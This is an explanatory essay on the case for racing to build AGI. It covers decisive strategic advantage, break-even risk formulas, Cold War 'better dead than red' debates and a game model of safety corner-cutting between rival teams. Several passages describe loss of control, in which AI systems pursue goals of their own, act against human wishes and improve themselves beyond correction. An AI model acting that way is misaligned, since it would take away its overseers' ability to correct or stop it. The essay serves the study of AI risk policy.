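# Decisive strategic advantage and the catastrophic risk that national AI projects accept

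## The argument for accepting catastrophic risk to win an AI race

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology or power large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals if it chooses. A number of strategists, company executives and officials, mostly in the United States, expect artificial intelligence (AI) to give such a lead to the first state that builds a powerful enough system. Many of them also grant that building it in a hurry could go disastrously wrong. Anyone who holds both beliefs has to weigh one against the other, and one way of weighing them runs like this:

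1. AI may give its first possessor a decisive strategic advantage.
2. A rival state is close to building such AI.
3. The rival's victory would be worse than a catastrophic AI accident, or nearly as bad.
4. Slowing down to make the technology safer raises the chance that the rival wins.
5. So a government should accept a high risk of such an accident rather than slow down.

In nearly all of this writing the government is that of the United States and the rival is China.

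Arguments about an AI race usually concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans, or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all of them. A catastrophe here is an accident or loss of control that kills or permanently disempowers most of humanity. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. Alignment, the main technical defence against loss of control, means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or users intend. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) instead sets the threshold for "catastrophic" at 100 million deaths or something comparably bad, and counts wars and deliberate misuse as well as accidents. Because definitions vary, different writers' estimates of the probability of catastrophe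 are seldom comparable.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also carefully reconstruct the case for racing, although they reject it. They define an actor as racing when its main aim in frontier AI is to speed up and reach AGI before others do. Such an actor refuses rules that would slow its own work and tries to slow its competitors. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions behind this policy: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it while competitors do not gets a decisive strategic advantage; a nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage; and somebody else is racing or probably will. None of these assumptions mentions accidents, whereas a defender of the five steps above can concede a good deal of danger and still want to race. The five-step version is therefore harder to answer with warnings alone.

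### From Bostrom's "project" to the state

The term goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable" complete world domination. Bostrom asked whether a single AI project, possibly a small one, could get so far ahead that it would dictate the future. *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) summary of his chapter, lists what would widen the gap between a leader and its followers: a fast takeoff above all, but also slow diffusion of ideas and anything that makes a lead easy to keep. In the historical cases Bostrom looked at, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. He thought a lead that short might be enough, because if progress accelerates steeply, a project that starts just behind can still be far inferior when the leader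 reaches superintelligence.

Domination is a demanding standard, and the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that it changes over time. A technology that would have allowed its owner to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. The entry also notes that dominating others may take much more than the ability to destroy them. The dominant party may also have to be safe from any attack that the others can mount.

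Grace's post includes a dissent by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who observed that new technologies normally spread, and that a small group with a technical edge still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. This objection is good against Bostrom's small project but weaker against a superpower, which starts with a large share of the world's economy and so needs a much smaller multiple. Grace similarly remarked that the United States might conceivably have dominated the world with the atomic bomb, but that a small group within the country would have found that hard.

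When a state replaces the project, however, the five steps assume that the state would hold the advantage. The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the danger of smarter-than-human AI, disputes this in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). It argues that advanced systems will probably have goals of their own, so using them to dominate other countries may be a fundamentally flawed plan. If the systems do have their own goals, they would hold the advantage instead of the state.

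The first two steps are also in tension. If a rival is close, the leader's margin is short, and a short margin decides the contest only if capabilities rise very quickly once the leader gets there. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that losing control is most likely under this same condition. They add that a rational rival who saw the advantage coming would treat it as an existential threat and might launch a preventive attack to stop the leader from gaining it. On their account, the race becomes more dangerous as the stakes of winning rise. Someone who relies heavily on step 1 therefore has to accept a higher risk in step 5, though this does not refute the five-step argument, whose conclusion already allows for a high risk.

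### What a rival's victory is worth

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the racers' reasoning with a payoff table for two states. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the order of the payoffs matters, and with this order each state does better by racing whatever the other does. Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then cut the value of a two-sided race from 2 to 1 to allow for its catastrophic risks. Each state still does better by racing, because 1 is more than 0. The advice would change only if a dangerous race were worth less than defeat. In a footnote they allow that this may be so, since extinction may be substantially worse than an adversary's dominance, but they set the point aside, although step 3 depends entirely on it.

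A different scale, with catastrophe at 0 and one's own victory at 1, makes the comparison explicit. The value of defeat, L, is how good the rival's victory is on that scale. L is below 0 for someone who would rather see humanity destroyed than see the rival win, and might be 0.6 for someone who expects life under the rival to be bad but bearable. Enmity, e, is how much worse the rival's victory is than one's own, so it equals 1 minus L. L and the odds of winning together determine the break-even risk, which is the probability of catastrophe at which racing and holding back have equal expected value.

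The main reason for a low L is the fear of a lasting dictatorship. An authoritarian state with a decisive advantage could abolish elections and make political control total, and perhaps nobody could ever undo it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) opposes racing but calls the fear of enduring totalitarian rule reasonable. It replies that an American monopoly could also empower dictators at home, which would narrow the gap between an American victory and an authoritarian state's victory.

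The argument also depends on whose welfare L measures. The case for racing usually rests on national self-interest, and a government that counts only its own citizens may assign defeat a very low value. To accept the argument, a person who counts everyone equally has to make the stronger assumption that one side's victory is much better for the world, and has to weigh that benefit against a catastrophe that would kill the rival's citizens and everybody else's as well.

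Step 4 is most plausible when the rival is also racing, since a project that slows down is then more likely to lose. But a rival can be close without racing. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently bent on reaching superintelligence first, and they warn that American talk of a race could push it into one. If they are right, slowing down might help keep China from racing. Two considerations favour racing. First, if a rival will race regardless, much of the danger exists whether or not one joins in, so the relevant risk is the amount that one's own racing adds. Second, slowing frontier AI might also delay safety research. Alignment researchers may learn most from the most capable systems, because it is often unclear whether results from weak systems hold for strong ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that a race shortens the time available for safety work at every level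 of capability, and that racing does nothing to solve problems like preventive war, where governments need time to negotiate.

### A "Manhattan Project" for AI

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) explicitly called for a race to AGI, recommending that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire it. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China, and it can make recommendations but cannot fund programs. All 12 members voted for the report, which made 32 recommendations and listed this one first among the ten they considered most important.

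The Commission defined AGI as systems that are as good as or better than humans across all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". This definition combines human-level AI and superintelligence, which most writers treat separately. The difference matters for step 1, because it is far from obvious that human-level AI would let anyone dominate. The Commission recommended that Congress give the executive branch broad authority and corresponding funding for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also recommended that the secretary of defense give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the top priority class for defence orders, which suppliers must fill ahead of others. Neither measure deals with accidents. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* quotes the Commission's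 judgment that the two countries were "neck and neck", but this is weak support for step 2 because the judgment covers critical and emerging technologies in general, and the leader varies from one to the next.

Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, replied the next day. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, Tegmark (2024) called an AGI race "a suicide race". He argued that a system better than humans at general problem-solving would also be better at building AI, so it could improve and copy itself at great speed, and that nobody has a reliable way to align it. In his view, competitors in a race would have no time to find one and every incentive to turn decisions over to the machine. He called the contest with China a "hopium war", fuelled by a delusion that the winner could control what it had built. He instead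 wanted "Tool AI" for industry, science, health care and defence.

If Tegmark is right about control, the first four steps of the argument no longer matter. Neither a state nor its rival can win such a race, so fear of the rival's victory is no reason to run it. The weak point is his confidence. He presented the impossibility of control as something the leading experts agree on. Experts may agree that no reliable method of control exists yet, but *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports little scientific consensus on how hard it will be to find one. A reader who puts the chance of losing control at 10% or 30%, rather than near certainty, still has to weigh that risk against defeat.

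The Manhattan Project comparison suggests a single laboratory under state command, whereas the Commission's contracts and priority ratings would mainly speed up private companies. Both are national AI projects, meaning efforts to build or field frontier AI that a state directs, funds or shields for strategic ends, whether or not private firms do the work. Hastings-Woodhouse describes the centralised form, in which one project under direct government control develops AGI, as the extreme end of a range. The US government might centralise development without nationalising any company. Under the Defense Production Act it can compel firms to accept contracts and can direct scarce materials and services, and by taking up most of the computing power it could in effect ban large training runs elsewhere. Lawyers might well contest that reading of the Act. When Hastings-Woodhouse wrote, in September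 2025, development was still mostly private, with minimal oversight.

The form of the project affects who decides how much danger to accept. In a centralised project, officials could set the limit themselves. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes risk thresholds beyond which work must halt, and a separate team to estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint. In state-backed private development, the companies make most of those choices, and a government accepts the resulting risk mainly by not intervening. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates both a US national project and light-touch private development "high" for loss of control. It rates the national project lower than private development for misuse, because fewer people would have access to the technology, but higher for war and for the entrenchment of a bad regime. These ratings are the judgments of a team that wants an international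 halt, and are not based on measurement.

### Tolerated risk and estimated risk

An actor's estimated risk is the probability of catastrophe it believes it faces, and its tolerated risk is the highest probability at which it would still go ahead. A decision to proceed shows only that the tolerated risk is at least as high as the estimated risk. Suppose two leaders each order a national AI project to go ahead at full speed, with the same budget. The first thinks that talk of catastrophe is a hoax and puts its probability near zero, while the second puts it at 20%. The second leader therefore tolerates a risk of at least 20%. The first leader's limit could be anywhere, and he might refuse to accept more than 1% if somebody convinced him that the danger was real.

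The literature contains both suspicions about real officials. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which would make them resemble the first leader. They also quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control, as the second leader would. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not claim to have found an official who thinks this way. Better evidence of danger might stop the first leader, but the second already believes in the danger and would need a reason to fear defeat less or to expect the rival to hold back as well.

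Public statements rarely show which case applies. President Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", quoted by Rendall and colleagues, expresses a view about the value of winning, but it doesn't reveal either probability. The two probabilities may also influence each other, since a leader who badly wants to race has a motive to believe that racing is safe.

### Two questions

The first question is whether the argument is sound. Decision theory can show which values of L and which odds of winning would justify a given risk, but it cannot supply those values. Strategic analysis can help assess steps 1 and 2, but there are no past cases of AGI to study. Game models can help assess step 4 by tracing how one side's choice changes the other's, though the results depend on payoffs the modeller chooses.

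The second question is whether states and people accept more risk as they near a capability that could decide a conflict. Whether they do is separate from whether the argument for doing so is good. A game model may predict that rational players will accept more risk, but showing that it happens takes observation. Nuclear history shows how leaders acted when the stakes were real, but there are only a handful of cases, and the records do not always separate how much risk people thought they faced from how much they would have accepted. In an experiment, a researcher can tell every participant the exact odds, which holds estimated risk fixed and makes tolerance observable, but the losses are small and the participants do not govern anything. Role-play exercises include more of the politics but give up some of that control. The words and conduct of governments since 2024 are the only direct evidence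 about the present contest. They show what officials chose to do, but usually not the probability they had in mind, so a government that has become more willing to accept risk can look just like one that now thinks the risk is lower.

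## Decision theory: when defeat would justify risking catastrophe

A government deciding whether to race faces three possible endings: it wins, its rival wins, or a catastrophe leaves no winner. Decision theorists, who study choice under uncertainty, usually compare gambles like this by their expected value, which is the sum of each ending's value multiplied by its probability. On the scale introduced earlier, catastrophe is worth 0, the government's own victory 1 and its rival's victory L.

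### The break-even risk

Let r be the probability of catastrophe if the government races, whoever causes it, and let q be the government's chance of winning if no catastrophe happens. It then wins with probability (1 − r)q and loses with probability (1 − r)(1 − q). Catastrophe adds nothing to the sum, so:

value of racing = (1 − r)(q + (1 − q)L)

Holding back has the same form, with its own risk r₀ and its own chance of winning q₀. The risk r₀ is usually above zero, because the rival's project can go wrong too, and a catastrophic accident would not stop at the border. Setting the two values equal and solving for r gives the break-even risk:

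break-even risk = 1 − (1 − r₀)(q₀ + (1 − q₀)L) / (q + (1 − q)L)

Suppose, for illustration, that the government has a 70% chance of winning if it races and 30% if it holds back, and that holding back still leaves a 5% risk of catastrophe from the rival's project. Someone who puts L at 0.2 values an accident-free race at 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76, and holding back at 0.95 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.418. Since 0.418 is 55% of 0.76, racing is better as long as its chance of avoiding catastrophe is above 55%, so the break-even risk is 45%. The break-even risk is about 9% for L = 0.9, 59% for L = 0 and 76% for L = −0.2.

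Enmity, e, is 1 minus L, and writing the formula in terms of it separates the danger that exists anyway from the danger worth adding:

break-even risk = r₀ + (1 − r₀) × e(q − q₀) / (1 − e(1 − q))

The numerator multiplies enmity by the improvement in the odds, so if either is zero, the government should accept no additional danger. Even a government that dreads its rival has no reason to take an extra risk that doesn't improve its chances.

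The table below gives the break-even risk under several assumptions. The first row is the example just worked.

| Chance of winning if racing / holding back | Risk if holding back | L = 0.9 | L = 0.6 | L = 0.2 | L = 0 | L = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% / 30% | 5% | 9% | 22% | 45% | 59% | 76% |
| 55% / 45% | 5% | 6% | 10% | 17% | 22% | 30% |
| 90% / 10% | 5% | 13% | 37% | 71% | 89% | no limit |
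| 70% / 30% | 0% | 4% | 18% | 42% | 57% | 75% |
| 70% / 30% | 20% | 23% | 35% | 54% | 66% | 80% |

The highest risk of catastrophe that someone should accept depends mostly on how bad they consider defeat, and a high limit normally requires a low L. For someone who finds defeat tolerable (L = 0.9), even a race that raises the chance of winning from 10% to 90% justifies a total risk of only 13%. How much racing helps matters far more to someone who thinks defeat is as bad as catastrophe (L = 0), because it can move their limit from 22% to 89%.

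A reckless rival slightly reduces the extra risk worth accepting in order to race. If the rival's own risk rises from 0% to 20%, the limit for L = 0.9 rises from 4% to 23%, but 20 of those 23 points are present even without racing. Racing can therefore add only about 3 points before exceeding the limit, compared with 4 if the rival were perfectly safe. The difference arises because a dangerous rival makes it less likely that anyone will survive to benefit from victory, which makes victory worth slightly less.

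"No limit" in the table means that holding back is worth less than catastrophe itself. In the first row this happens once L falls below about −0.43, and the formula then implies that a government should race even if it is certain the race will destroy everyone. Hardly anyone would race in that case, which is some reason to doubt that people who talk as if L were far below zero really mean it.

The formula treats the rival's conduct as fixed, although a rival may respond to one's choice, and it assumes that a lead in AI would be decisive. It also allows only two options, although the break-even risk depends on the best available alternative to racing. Suppose that with L = 0.2 the government could get an agreement that gave each side an even chance and cut the total risk to 2%. That agreement would be worth 0.98 × 0.6 = 0.588, which would lower the break-even risk from 45% to 23%.

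### "Better dead than red"

People argued about L during the Cold War, when the catastrophe was nuclear war and the defeat was Soviet domination. Taken literally, "better dead than red" means that L is below 0, while "better red than dead" means only that L is above 0. A person with L = 0.2 agrees with the second slogan but would still, in the example, accept a 45% risk of death for everyone.

Some people apparently did hold the first view about humanity as a whole. The philosopher Bertrand Russell writes in his autobiography that he was horrified to hear Eleanor Roosevelt say, during a BBC discussion of nuclear weapons, that she would rather see the human race destroyed than have it succumb to Communism (reproduced on the web page *Bertrand Russell Quotes*). The source for her remark is Russell's recollection rather than her own writing.

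In *Has Man a Future?*, Russell (1961) argued against that ranking. He began with Patrick Henry, the American revolutionary who asked for liberty or death. Henry's slogan made sense, Russell argued, because his death could have helped to bring about liberty for others. A nuclear war could not bring about ordered liberty. It might end the species or leave a few bands of plunderers, and at best it would produce harsh governments that rationed every necessity. Even if Communism were as bad as its worst enemies claimed, Russell added, later generations could improve it, whereas nobody could build anything on "a world of corpses". He made the same argument to Communists who would rather see humanity die than let the capitalists win.

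Russell's point about Henry does not carry over easily to AI. Both sides would lose a nuclear war, so neither could get what it wanted by fighting, but an AI race might go well and give the winner what it raced for. A defender of racing can therefore say that, unlike Russell's fanatics, he has a chance of getting what he is risking catastrophe for. Russell's second argument, that people can recover from tyranny but not from death, does carry over.

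The American philosopher Sidney Hook (1962) took the other side in *Partisan Review*. He thought the choice between nuclear war and surrender "patently absurd", since the West was then suffering neither, and he warned that a West which disarmed might end up both red and dead. He saw the stake as the freedom to say no to tyranny, for which the West had fought Hitler. He also argued from consistency, asking why, if fear of a nuclear holocaust justifies giving in, anyone had expected the people who died resisting Hitler to fight evils that their successors would find tolerable.

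The obvious answer is that the resisters risked their own lives and their countries, not the species. Hook disputed this too, calling the prediction that a nuclear war would destroy all life "the sheerest dogmatism". Much of his disagreement with Russell was therefore about the estimated risk rather than L. Russell thought a Nazi victory would have been an appalling disaster, and he did not blame the scientists who hurried to build an atomic bomb before Hitler could. Hook also reminded his readers that Russell had once urged the West to use its atomic monopoly to threaten the Kremlin. Someone can hold both of Russell's positions without changing his view of Communism, because the best choice depends on r as well as L. A confrontation was far less dangerous for humanity when only one side had the bomb than after both sides had hydrogen bombs.

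Hook was writing for a symposium, *The Cold War and the West* (1962), in which another contributor complained that the slogans hid the practical question. Declaring that nothing could justify a nuclear war "is to say less than meets the eye", because some risk of one would remain whatever anybody did. The practical question was how to balance the risk of war against the risk of Communist expansion, when reducing one might increase the other. This is very close to the comparison in the formula. The literary critic Irving Howe, also a contributor, was impatient with both slogans. He thought the terrible choice might come one day, but that it was pointless to make it in advance while other courses were still open.

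Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, take the slogan to mean that defeat by an adversary is worse than a risk of nuclear war. Applying it to AI, they warn that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control. They expect that some officials would gamble if the only options were to "risk omnicide or lose", and they call the result of several powers gambling at once "global Russian roulette". If two projects each carry an independent 20% risk, the combined risk is 36%. They want governments to keep the risk near the limit that the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly set for the first atomic test, three in a million.

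The warning about officials is more plausible than the slogan makes it sound. In the illustrative example, a break-even risk of 10% requires an L of only about 0.87. An official who thought a Chinese victory would be somewhat worse than an American one, but far less bad than extinction, could reach a break-even risk of 10% or more through ordinary expected-value reasoning.

But a double-digit limit may still be too low to justify racing. Hendrycks and colleagues also think that if people start a "full-throttle" process in which AI systems develop their successors without human help, losing control is "highly likely and the default". If "highly likely" means 80% or more, the risk exceeds every limit in the table's first row, and anyone who shares their estimate should refuse to race even with an L of −0.2. To justify racing, the officials they worry about would have to be more optimistic about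 control than Hendrycks and colleagues are, or hate defeat even more than an L of −0.2 implies.

### Whether defeat would be permanent

The most common objection to a low L is Russell's claim that tyranny, unlike extinction, can be undone. He pointed out that people eventually reformed or swept away the many dreadful tyrannies in history.

Hook had a reply that fits AI better than it fitted the Soviet Union. He noted that resistance to Hitler had depended on countries that were still free or still at war with him. A Communist government with a monopoly of nuclear weapons would face no such countries. It could order a community to hand over its resistance fighters or be destroyed, and people would then give the fighters up for the same reasons that they had disarmed. At the end of his contribution to *The Cold War and the West*, Hook hoped that the peoples of the Communist world would one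 day free themselves, but he was counting on a strong free society outside the Soviet Union to encourage them. A decisive strategic advantage would put that outside society at the victor's mercy. AI could also help a regime last through automated surveillance, which Hendrycks and colleagues say might enable an "unshakable totalitarian regime". Past dictators needed many people to watch and punish the rest, and those people could change sides.

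Both claims fit into L. Suppose, again for illustration, that a tyranny which eventually ends is worth 0.95, because most of the future is still to come, and a permanent one is worth 0.1. A 10% chance of permanence gives an L of about 0.87 and a break-even risk of 10% in the first example. A 50% chance gives an L of about 0.53 and a break-even risk of 26%, and a 90% chance gives 0.19 and 46%. Two people with identical values could therefore differ by more than 30 percentage points in the risk they would accept, only because they disagree about how long an AI-supported dictatorship would last. No such regime has existed, so the chance of permanence is a guess, and it probably deserves more attention than the slogans do.

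Permanence alone cannot make L negative, because a tyranny that lasts for ever is still better than extinction if the lives under it are worth living. Someone who thinks L is negative must believe that most of those lives would be worse than no life at all, or that something such as human dignity matters so much that its loss outweighs the value of those lives. Hook comes near the second view when he describes the defendants at Stalin's Moscow Trials as "brain-washed creatures who once were men", but he doesn't argue for it at the scale of a whole species.

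The danger of dictatorship at home, which Rendall and colleagues raise, increases L once the scale is reset so that victory is again worth 1. If L starts at 0.2 and victory has a 20% chance of ending in a domestic dictatorship as bad as the rival's, the break-even risk falls from 45% to 43%. With a 50% chance, the break-even risk falls to 37%. The objection is strong only for someone who thinks dictatorship is nearly as likely after winning as after losing.

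### Imposing the risk on others

A catastrophe would also kill people who have no part in the contest. Russell asked how dislike of Communism could give anyone the right to inflict death on innumerable people in India and Africa "who wish only to be let alone". He thought a country may have a right to defend its own form of government, but that this cannot include a right to exterminate millions who want to keep out of the quarrel. Worldview's *To the Summit—Reluctantly* reports a related point by the political theorist Hannah Arendt, that a man may choose between liberty and death for himself but not for the whole human race.

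Defenders of racing can answer that the bystanders would also have to live under the tyranny, and haven't consented to that either. They would also be exposed to the rival's accidents if everyone else held back. This answer has some force, but it assumes that the bystanders dread the rival as much as the racer does. Suppose the racing government's L is 0.2, so that its limit is 45%, while a neutral government sees only a modest difference between the two possible winners and puts L at 0.9, so that its limit is 9%. A race that carries a 30% risk is then worth taking for the racing government but not for the neutral one. If the neutral country doesn't care who wins, all of the added risk is a loss to it.

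Russell's objection would still apply even if everyone agreed about L, because it is a claim about rights. Expected value counts a death that one's own project causes the same as a death that one fails to prevent. A person who accepts Russell's claim can refuse to race even when the risk is below break-even, without having miscalculated.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) examines what consent would require. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers first, but AI companies have asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking. Häggström doubts that medical-style informed consent can work at this scale, because it would give every individual a veto and no large engineering project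 could go ahead. He asks instead for collective democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. Even that would be incomplete for a race between states, since a national election gives foreigners no vote.

Häggström's taxi example also differs from a race in the size of the expected benefit. The driver would save five minutes, and the companies he criticises would gain a useful product, while a government in a race thinks it is preventing a tyranny. The example shows that small benefits cannot justify a 1% risk to other people's lives, but it does not settle whether a very large benefit could.

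The expected loss also depends on whether future people count. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, or 10 billion if we include 10¹⁶ potential future people, a figure he takes from Bostrom. He distrusts calculations that multiply tiny probabilities by enormous stakes, and he thinks it unnecessary to appeal to distant generations when the danger threatens people now alive. His first worry hardly applies to the risks in the table, because 10% isn't a tiny probability, and a 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths. Counting future people doesn't clearly favour either side. It makes both extinction and permanent tyranny much worse, so it raises L for those who expect tyranny to end and lowers it for those who expect it to last.

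### Who supplies the probabilities

Nobody has measured r, q or L for an AI race, and the people who offer estimates often have something to gain. Rendall and colleagues note that the technology industry does much of the lobbying behind talk of a race with China. They say some of those who spread this talk probably believe it, and others may be deliberately inflating the threat. They compare this with earlier cases in which groups with privileged information and an interest in competitive policies exaggerated foreign dangers.

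Small biases in the same direction quickly add up. Suppose an impartial analyst puts L at 0.6, thinks racing would raise the chance of winning from 40% to 60%, and estimates the risk of a race at 20%. With the rival's risk still at 5%, the break-even risk is 14%, so the analyst advises against racing. An enthusiast puts L at 0.2, thinks racing would raise the chance of winning from 30% to 70%, and estimates the risk of a race at 10%. None of these numbers is absurd on its own, but the break-even risk is now 45%, and the enthusiast thinks the case for racing is overwhelming.

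Hook would have said that the bias also runs the other way, since he accused his opponents of "macabre death mongering" that exaggerated every danger. A government that refuses to guess still has to choose between racing and holding back. Uncertainty about r is no reason to ignore it. The value of racing falls in a straight line as r rises, so if that uncertainty is independent of the other quantities, only the average value of r matters. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 50% should act as if it were 25.5%.

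Some people would rather use a rule that needs fewer numbers, but such rules still tend to depend on how defeat ranks against catastrophe. Under one such rule, a government chooses whatever makes the worst outcome least likely. If the worst outcome is catastrophe, the government should never accept more risk than it already faces, which is 5% in the example, but if it is defeat, the government should race whatever the risk of catastrophe. Under another rule, the government minimises the chance that either defeat or catastrophe happens. In the example this gives a limit of 59%, the same as for L = 0, because it treats the two as equally bad.

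William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years, discusses the first atomic test in *Principles for the AGI Race*. He wasn't sure what chance of destroying the world would have been too high, but "likely 1 in 1000" would have been. Expected value alone gives such a strict limit for an AI race only if one thinks defeat is nearly as good as victory. With no risk from the rival and the usual odds of 70% and 30%, L would have to be about 0.9975. Saunders bases his caution on standards of evidence instead. He thinks nobody should impose a significant risk on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit, and that the benefits should exceed the costs by a wide margin, perhaps tenfold, in case the calculation is wrong. He also wants independent reviewers, and at least some decision-makers with no money or power at stake, because people who have spent years building something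 find it hard to think critically about its dangers.

Putting the tenfold margin into the formula lowers the limit from 45% to 9% when L = 0.2. Without the margin, racing could add up to 40 percentage points to the rival's 5% and still be worthwhile. If the benefit has to be ten times the cost, racing can add only 4 points. Saunders accepts that one should weigh how bad the rival's victory would be, and he admits he fears an authoritarian state with dangerous technology, but he is more afraid of both sides escalating and cutting corners on safety.

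Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a system. He borrows the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction from AI that a person would accept. Aaronson set his own at 2%, because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström doesn't give his own figure, but he says it is far below the present risk, which he thinks is well into double digits.

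He also warns against applying any such limit to one step at a time. If each new model carried an independent 2% risk of extinction, the total risk would exceed 50% after 35 releases. A government in a race could make the same error, because it would probably have to decide many times whether to continue. A break-even risk of 45% covers the whole race, but a government that accepted 45% at each of three stages would face a total risk of 83%.

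## Game models: whether risk rises as rivals draw level

The break-even formula leaves out the possibility that a rival may start cutting corners when it sees the other side doing so. Game theorists account for such reactions by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) does this for a race to build AI, and later models of AI races still build on it.

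### Two teams that know each other's strength

Each team in the model has a capability c for building AI and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That team avoids catastrophe with probability equal to its own s. Payoffs use the same scale as the break-even formula, and a team gets 1 − e (L in that formula) if another team's AI succeeds.

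A team that gives up all its precautions raises its score by 1, so a lead of 0.2 in capability is worth a fifth of that gain.

Suppose there are two teams, both know both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under s − D. It would then win and avoid catastrophe with probability s − D, so overtaking is worth about s − D to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore attractive when

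s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader can choose a safety level of up to D/e, capped at 1, without giving the follower a reason to overtake. At that maximum, the risk of catastrophe is 1 minus the safety level. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the risk is 60%. The follower could overtake with a safety of 0.2, which would be worth 0.2, but accepting defeat is also worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so it has no reason to try. In the break-even formula, the follower already faces a 60% risk and could raise its chance of winning from 0 to 1, so its break-even risk is 80%, the same as the risk it would run by overtaking.

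The table shows the risk for other leads.

| Leader's lead, D | e = 0.1 | e = 0.25 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As the lead shrinks to nothing, the risk rises to 100% for any enmity above zero. Even teams that think defeat is 90% as good as victory take almost no precautions if they are close enough. But a leader whose lead is at least as large as the enmity can be completely safe.

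In this model, the leader takes more risk as the gap closes because a smaller lead leaves less room for precautions. Enmity stays the same, and both teams know the exact odds. The leader would accept even more risk if it had to. In the example with a 60% risk, losing to a follower with a safety of 0.2 would be worth only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the leader, so it would accept a risk of up to 90% to avoid losing. It stops at 60% because that is enough to win.

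If both teams took full precautions, the leader would still win, but it would get 1 instead of 0.4, and the follower would get 0.5 instead of 0.2. Both would gain from agreeing to do this, but somebody would have to enforce the agreement, because the follower could win by dropping its safety to just under 0.8, and would then get almost 0.8 instead of 0.5.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the follower's. How safe the leader can be depends on how badly the follower would take defeat, regardless of how much the leader fears losing. For example, if the United States were ahead by 0.2, lowering China's enmity from 0.5 to 0.25 would cut the risk from 60% to 20%, even if the United States feared a Chinese victory as much as before. A leader that wants to be safe therefore has a selfish reason to make its victory less frightening to its rival.

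The model excludes enmities above 1, where defeat is worse than catastrophe. Extending the formula would suggest that safety keeps falling, to 0.1 when D = 0.2 and e = 2. But the follower can't reduce its safety below 0, so it can never overtake a leader whose safety equals D. With D = 0.2, the risk therefore stays at 80% for every e of 1 or more. This ceiling exists only because losers in the model can't cause a catastrophe. A real follower with an e above 1 would rather see the leader's AI fail disastrously than succeed, so it might sabotage the leader's precautions or withhold a discovery that would make the leader's AI safer.

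### What the teams know and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when capabilities vary. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ. A high µ means that skill matters more than corner-cutting, and a low µ means the opposite. Their formulas give these risks:

| Setting | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
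|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5, µ = 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is safest when no team knows any team's strength, including its own, because a team then can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would win it the race. They thought AI research in 2013 was close to this, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

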